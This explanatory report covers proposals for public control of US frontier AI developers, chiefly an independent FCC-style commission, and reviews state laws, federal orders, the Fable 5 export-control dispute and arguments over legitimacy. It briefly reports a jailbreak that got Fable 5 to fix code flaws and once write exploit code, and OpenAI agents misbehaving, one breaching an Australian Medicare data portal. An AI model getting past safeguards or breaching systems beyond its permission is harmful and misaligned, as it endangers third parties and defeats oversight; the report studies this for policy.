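# Public control of AI developers and the proposal for an independent US oversight commission

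## What would public control of AI developers mean?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. Lawmakers usually define frontier developers by the computing power they use to train their models, their revenue, or both. In the broadest sense, public control means that people acting for the public, and not only a company's owners and managers, decide what the company may build and release. As of December 2026, no single US agency holds that power over frontier developers. One proposal would give it to an independent federal commission modeled on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has regulated American broadcasting since 1934.

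A developer usually decides how long to test a new model, which requests the model should refuse, and who gets access and when, but the government sometimes intervenes. In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off access to its newest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls on national security grounds, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make these decisions in private meetings, and that neither group answers to voters for them. Abiri (2026) describes a "political community deficit" in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, meaning that no democratic body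 has the authority to determine the principles that govern how AI behaves.

People who share that complaint can want very different remedies. *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the options under discussion in Washington ranged from voluntary cooperation to nationalisation.

### Four meanings of public control

The most familiar kind of public control is regulation by a government agency. The company stays in private hands, and officials set limits on it using powers that Congress has given them by law. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes an agency that could make rules for AI companies, investigate them and fine them. Owners and managers would still decide whatever the rules left open.

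Under public ownership, control comes instead from owning all or part of a company. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with $200 million or more in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so it would reach well beyond the frontier developers. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, including members who represent labour, privacy, public safety, AI safety and fund management, and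 no more than four could come from one party.

The commission would also vote the shares. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the purpose as blocking decisions that hurt Americans and pushing for policies that help them. This wording fits the commission's voting power, since half of the votes is enough to block a shareholder resolution that needs a majority, but passing one takes at least one more vote. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value a year, or $350 billion on the office's estimate of $7 trillion. A payment of $1,000 to every American would use up nearly all of that, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the summary also lists.

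Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square predicted that it would handicap American companies and drive them abroad. The drafters tried to prevent such departures with rules against moving offshore to escape the tax. Some form of public stake nevertheless has unexpected supporters. *Public ownership of AI?* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he supported the principle but not the 50 per cent. President Trump spoke of making the public "partners in this revolution", which he described as sharing in the industry's success. A stake that pays dividends but carries no votes would give the public an income from AI companies without any control over them.

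Governments could also own AI without owning any part of the existing companies. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Nathan Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) argued for a federal agency that would build models and offer them to everyone, much as the government runs the postal service. Private developers would face a public competitor but remain free to release what they liked.

A third approach gives the public seats on the company's board. Abdul El-Sayed, in his campaign for a US Senate seat in Michigan, proposed that the public should appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors of every frontier developer, a majority that goes further than Sanders's half. The plan, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm*, would also turn each developer into a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to balance the public interest against profit, and would bar the public directors from later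 jobs at major technology companies. El-Sayed cites Norway's board seats at the energy company Equinor as a precedent. He does not settle who would appoint the directors or which voters would elect them, and a board of presidential appointees would be very different from an elected one. The plan combines board seats with other methods, endorsing the Sanders stake and calling for a safety agency in the style of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before they go on sale.

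Direct participation gives at least part of the work to ordinary people instead of officials or shareholders. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot, give them time to learn about a subject, and ask them for recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend, and a weighted draw picked 40 of them to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics. They made 20 proposals, including one for a federal AI office, but no authority is obliged to adopt any of them. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’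 Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A four-day citizens' assembly asks a lot of volunteers but gives them little time to learn how a frontier model fails. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, accepts this limit and proposes that assemblies decide in advance how much risk a society should bear and what officials may do in an emergency, then judge afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. Specialists would still diagnose technical incidents. On this view, another body would have to handle daily supervision, and it would look much like a regulatory agency.

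### What a regulatory agency does

Congress creates a federal agency by statute, and the statute sets out what the agency may do. If Congress told an agency to make sure that new AI models do not help people build biological weapons, five kinds of power might be relevant.

- **Rulemaking.** The agency publishes a draft rule, for instance a list of tests that every frontier developer must run. It takes comments from companies, scientists and anyone else, then issues a final text that binds the industry. Courts can review the result.
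- **Licensing.** The agency forbids developers to release a model until it has given permission, and it may attach conditions.
- **Inspection.** Staff demand records, question employees, or run the tests themselves.
- **Enforcement.** When a developer skips the tests, the agency orders it to comply or seeks a penalty.
- **Adjudication.** If the developer disputes the charge, officials hear evidence and decide the individual case, usually with an appeal to a federal court.

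Licensing is the most disputed form of control. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, wrote for Brookings that a licence both grants a privilege and imposes responsibilities. The privilege can shut out competitors, which is one reason an established company might welcome licensing. The FCC oversees more than three million licences, so the method can work at scale, though judging a new AI model is much harder than overseeing most radio licence holders.

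An agency may have only some of the five powers. Sunstein would let his commission make rules, investigate, require reports from companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. On licensing, he writes only that the case "is not clear".

### One head, several heads, or the industry itself

Congress also has to choose who runs the agency. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is an executive agency with one head, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. A single head can decide quickly, and the public knows whom to blame. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer*, executive agencies are subject to direct presidential control, while Congress designs independent agencies to be comparatively free of it.

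An independent commission is led by several members who vote on its decisions. The oldest federal example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways. Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Is Coming for US Independent Regulators* lists its features: five commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate; six-year terms that ended at different times, so that no president could replace everyone at once; no more than three members from one party; and removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers call this last rule for-cause removal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FCC are later multi-member commissions, though their details differ. Sunstein prefers this form for AI because several members deliberate more and bring more perspectives to the top of the agency.

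A self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which considers FINRA unconstitutional, quotes a supporter's account of how the arrangement differs from a private club: firms must join, the supervising agency can veto the organisation's actions, and a member who loses a case can appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for frontier AI in July 2026 (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop a similar plan, according to Claims Journal (2026).

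Supervision is the easiest part to leave out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been building a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they say is modelled on FINRA. Austin points out that no agency supervises it as the SEC supervises FINRA. Without that supervision, it is an industry association with safety standards, and the public has no more control over it than over the companies.

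Some commissions only advise and have no power to regulate. In October 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026) proposed that Congress set up a temporary commission of committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public-interest representatives and independent experts. It would have six months to make a first report on the government's own role and capabilities, the duties of those who develop and deploy AI, the sharing of information about risks, and alliances abroad. Baird's precedent is the 9/11 Commission, whose findings Congress turned into law. Such a commission can inform and persuade Congress, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Economy of the Future Commission Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner), would create an advisory body on AI and the economy whose members would also only recommend legislation. An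 advisory commission might well come before a regulatory one, and Baird offers hers as a way for Congress to work out what to legislate.

### The FCC-style proposal and its tension

Versions of the FCC-style proposal differ in detail but share the same basic design. Congress would create a permanent commission of perhaps five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for fixed, staggered terms, with a limit on the number from one party. The commission could write binding rules for frontier developers, demand information, investigate and impose penalties. In stronger versions it could also grant or refuse licences according to the public interest. Topper's *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission* draws the most direct parallel with broadcasting. Congress declared in 1927 that the airwaves belonged to the public, and Topper, a retired engineer, wants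 it to declare the same of knowledge in the public domain, with the commission as trustee over how developers use that knowledge in training. He also wants the commission to require AI systems to be truthful, a power over content that is not in Sunstein's list. Some supporters of a new agency are former FCC officials. Hundt, who chaired the FCC in the 1990s, wants an expert body to work with the AI companies, as he writes in *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) quotes Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, telling a conference that "you actually need another agency".

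Under the proposal, the public would control AI developers through officials it cannot easily remove. With five members, five-year terms and one seat opening each year, a new president might not have appointed a majority until the third year in office. Voters who backed that president to slow or speed up AI development would have to wait too. In a fact sheet quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Order to Curb Independent Agencies Has an Open Legal Path*, the White House made this complaint about existing commissions, including the FCC, saying they wield "enormous power over the American people without Presidential oversight". Cato Institute (2026) likewise objects that officials who can investigate, judge and fine should answer to the elected president.

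Supporters want the delay because it shields commissioners from political pressure. Austin reports that in 2026 Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. A commissioner who can defy a president and keep her seat can judge a model's safety on the evidence, and Sunstein favours independence in principle because it reduces such pressure. Hundt also defends the commission as democratic, because commissioners from both parties vote on rules that carry out a law both parties helped to pass. It works as a small re-enactment of Congress, and its chair has to bargain with the other side. The commission is then accountable through the legislature rather than the White House. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it doubtful whether Congress can still protect commissioners from dismissal.

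How much the commission's independence conflicts with democratic control depends partly on the statute. If Congress decides which risks are unacceptable and leaves the commission to work out the tests, elected politicians make the main choice and experts insulated from political pressure apply it. If Congress requires only that developers serve the public interest, the commissioners decide both which risks are unacceptable and how to test for them.

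## Who oversees frontier AI developers now?

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, so the main American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from three states. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with the companies, but in June 2026 it used export law to force two Anthropic models offline within hours.

### Binding duties under state law

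California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that only a handful of models on the market clear the computing threshold, and that the threshold measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do.

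California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

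New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the threshold.

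Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

Supporters of stricter rules object that these laws let companies choose their own standards. In the opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield says that publishing a framework leaves developers "grading their own homework". An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but Hadfield wants outside testers to examine the models themselves against a government standard. California and New York do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

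### Federal orders and voluntary promises

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and a federal framework that would forbid conflicting state laws. Only Congress could enact that framework. In the meantime, the president directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the order.

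By then the administration had also begun to want access to new models before their public release. On 2 June 2026, after a postponement in May, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that developers could voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. They would also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, technology companies and infrastructure operators would find and fix software flaws.

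The length of the review, which developers can legally refuse, was negotiated. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed text with the May draft, which allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR interprets the 30 days as running before a developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, so the public might wait longer.

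The administration completed the voluntary framework for these reviews on 3 August. A White House official confirmed this but did not disclose the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders could not tell at that point which models it covered or what the government would test for.

On 29 September, the president issued an order on "super intelligence" and the White House reached an accord with the industry, Nextgov reported. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the accord. The White House now handles the subject through its Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should respond to AI, according to *White House's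 AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period runs until mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report there from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed to dates at a meeting with the SI Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company promised:

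- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits. However, the pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will choose them. Months before the accord, Hatheway (2026) pointed out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that any outside audit would be difficult in practice because the companies control most of the data and computing power an auditor needs.

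### The Fable 5 dispute

Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department resorted to compulsory measures. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

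Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

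On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own staff. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

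Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

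Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals and identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Under both provisions, the department had to explain why using Fable 5 counted as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the company's servers, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives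 passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's legal framework at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the department could cite distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the order, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

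Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had also shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

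Officials considered the threat more serious and the company careless. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official accused the company of "recklessness". Officials' trust in Anthropic had already weakened. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the company had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond the 111 the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

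The department published no evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether it had overreacted or Anthropic had played down a real danger. The lack of evidence also made it hard to dispel suspicions of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. An administration official told Axios that the controls did not cover other companies' models because none was as capable as Mythos.

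Anthropic obeyed but objected that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process for doing so.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Stanciuc (2026) reported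 in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that in exchange the company agreed to search for security risks on its own initiative, tell officials about any malicious use it found, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

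The government had thus used the threat of penalties to get much of the cooperation that the June order had left voluntary. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that future models at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. A licensing law would normally set the standard a company must meet and a process for contesting a refusal. Anthropic instead got a private letter, then had to negotiate informally with officials by phone and in person in Washington. Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process.

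### What CAISI and the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, has much of the government's technical expertise but no power to block a model. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards but does not regulate. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, mainly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway counted five developers with agreements in May 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft later stayed out of the September accord, which was also voluntary.

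In the Fable 5 dispute, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Under current law, CAISI can give such opinions, but it cannot require a developer to submit a model or delay a release. A House bill would give it a larger role in deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforcement powers, but they come from a general consumer protection law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised safety tests it had never run, the FTC could investigate, demand documents and seek an order to stop the deception. It can also require companies to provide information without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions.

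The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can seek penalties when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This is hard to prove for a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone. The FTC also has no general power to license models or require tests before release. It could still give the September accord a little legal force, because a company that falsely claimed in public to have hired an auditor might be charged with deception.

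### The European contrast

In the European Union, a single public body, the European Commission's AI Office, has binding powers over many of the same companies. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which applies to American developers that offer models in Europe. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model.

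| Duty | Who enforces it | Does it bind? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days (California, SB 53) | State attorney general | Yes, since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours (New York, RAISE Act) | State attorney general | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
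| Undergo annual independent audits (Illinois, SB 315) | State of Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | State enforcement action |
| Give the government up to 30 days with a new model (June 2026 order) | Nobody | No | No legal penalty |
| Hire an external auditor and set internal safety standards (September accord) | Nobody; the SI Force agreed the dates | No | No penalty for missing a date; possible FTC action over false public claims |
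| Submit models to CAISI for testing | Nobody | No | No legal penalty for declining |
| Get an export licence when the Commerce Department demands one | Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Yes, though lawyers dispute whether it covers use of a model | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | Yes | An order to stop; fines usually only for breaking an order or rule |
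| Test models with systemic risk, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (EU AI Act) | AI Office, European Commission | Yes, for models offered in the EU | Fines up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

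## Should the public or the companies decide?

A commission would need some right to overrule private companies, and a developer would need some right to take risks on everyone else's behalf, even if both assessed those risks perfectly. Philosophers call a right to make binding decisions for other people legitimate authority, and they disagree about where it comes from. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. His account gives expertise a large role. David Estlund objected in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing what other people should do does not by itself give someone the right to command them.

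*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes legitimacy as people's acceptance that a decision came from a fair and well-considered process, even when they dislike the result. It also separates four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people use it, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about its use, development and release. Sharing decisions can conflict with wider access, because the public might vote to restrict a dangerous model. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended giving away its image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of powerful technology, though nobody had elected his company to make that choice either.

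### Arguments for public control

The simplest argument for public control is that people who bear a serious danger should have a say in whether others create it. A frontier model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital or grow a pathogen endangers people who never used it and never agreed to its release. A developer cannot ask each of them, so a public body has to act for them. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, which calls for citizens' assemblies to set binding limits on AI, says developers are "accountable to no one but their investors".

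Robert Nozick gave a well-known reply to arguments of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to one woman, her choice affects all their lives, but none of them gets a vote, so being affected by a decision does not by itself give someone a right to make it. However, the rejected suitors lose something they never had a right to, while the victims of an engineered pathogen lose their lives. Nozick's reply is therefore a stronger objection to a public veto on a chatbot's tone than to limits on mass-casualty risks. Even for those risks, the argument for public control supports general limits on danger, similar to speed limits, more clearly than it supports public approval of every release.

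The argument from risk also leaves open which public should decide. A US commission would answer to Americans, but people all over the world use the models it would oversee. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions can settle only matters that stay within the borders of democratic societies.

Another argument is that nobody should be the only judge of a question when they profit from the answer. Developers earn money from the releases whose safety they judge, so someone without that stake should at least check their judgement. Developers can answer that a disaster would ruin them too, and that they have restrained themselves with unusual boards, trusts and published promises. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic cast doubt on how well such restraints work.

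In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which was responsible for protecting the company's mission of benefiting humanity, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" with it. Within days he was reinstated and the board was replaced. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found a similar weakness further down the company. The board relied on a Safety Advisory Group for information about dangerous capabilities, but the chief executive appointed the group's members, who had no protection from dismissal. Caputo proposes giving such teams some of the safeguards of an independent agency, including protection from removal and their own funds, and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. Altman's removal and return are evidence that an internal check can fail when it confronts the chief executive,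 but only weak evidence that profit made OpenAI's models less safe, because the board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of a dangerous release.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the February decision, and the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signatures show how widely the company was distrusted, though they do not show that any particular model was unsafe.

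A more sympathetic explanation for dropping the commitments is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China. He also promised to slow development of the most advanced models after a series of security breaches in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But if competition can make a company give up a promise of restraint, its good intentions are not enough, and the restraint has to bind its rivals as well. An industry agreement might do that, but every company that signed it would have the same financial interest in weak terms.

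The strongest argument for outside control is that the public can hold a developer to account only if someone outside the company knows what its models do. The developer has most of that knowledge and can often choose how much to share, so the public needs the power to demand it. MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, cites a precedent from car safety. After the Ford-Firestone tyre crisis, Congress made companies report deaths and injuries to a database so that regulators and the public could spot patterns early.

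OpenAI has disclosed a lot voluntarily, but often late. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases, published by 16 October, in which the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaved. Most dated from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters even for a minor breach, because a government cannot repair its systems after an intrusion it doesn't know about.

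Developers sometimes have a good reason for secrecy. METR, an independent evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it could do harm. But an inspector can read a document without publishing it, so this reason justifies hiding the evidence from rivals but not from a regulator. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, an error that readers without inside access would have struggled to detect. The demand for openness applies to regulators too, since the Commerce Department published no evidence for its order in the Fable 5 dispute.

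The broadest argument is that anyone with lasting power over the conditions of other people's lives owes them a justification that they can examine and contest. Developers influence which jobs survive, how countries defend themselves and what people believe when they choose what their models do and who can use them, so those choices need a public justification. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that good behaviour is not enough, because the slave of a kind master is still unfree, since the master can change his mind. Abiri's complaint about a political community deficit also applies here, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) directs it at the written principles that Anthropic chose for its models. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private control over speech and access on this scale as power "without recognized authorship".

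Newspapers, universities and search engines also shape what people believe, and few supporters of democracy want an agency to run them. People can leave them for alternatives, as they can with a chatbot. The strength of this argument depends on whether people have a real choice. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust official, argue that a handful of firms control the models, the computing power and the software that connects them to applications. They want an expert federal agency to set rules for those firms. Customers can at least switch between the firms, but switching does not restore a worker's lost job. Competition law could reduce the concentration without giving a commission any say over a model's answers, which would be much the same power that makes people uneasy about developers.

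### Arguments for leaving the companies free

Opponents of public control can appeal to ownership and freedom of research. People may use their property and study what they like unless they violate someone else's rights. Developers own their models, and building a new one is a form of research. The state therefore needs a strong reason to interfere, and an industry's importance is not enough. The usual reply is that neither freedom includes a right to endanger others. Seger and colleagues compare restrictions on AI with the controls on certain medicines and on laboratories with potential hazards.

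One Project goes further and denies that the models are wholly private, because developers train them on writing, art and code that the public created. This reply is weaker, since a novelist who learned to write from library books does not owe the library a vote on her next novel. The ownership argument still leaves the regulator with the burden of proof. It gives a university laboratory that trains a modest model much stronger protection than a company whose research could hurt outsiders.

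Others argue that developers should decide, because decisions that need expertise should go to people who have it. Few voters can tell a trivial flaw in a model's safeguards from a serious one, and developers employ many of the people who can. But this is an argument for letting experts decide, and they need not work for the developers' owners. An agency can hire experts too, and those at a company work under managers who can overrule them.

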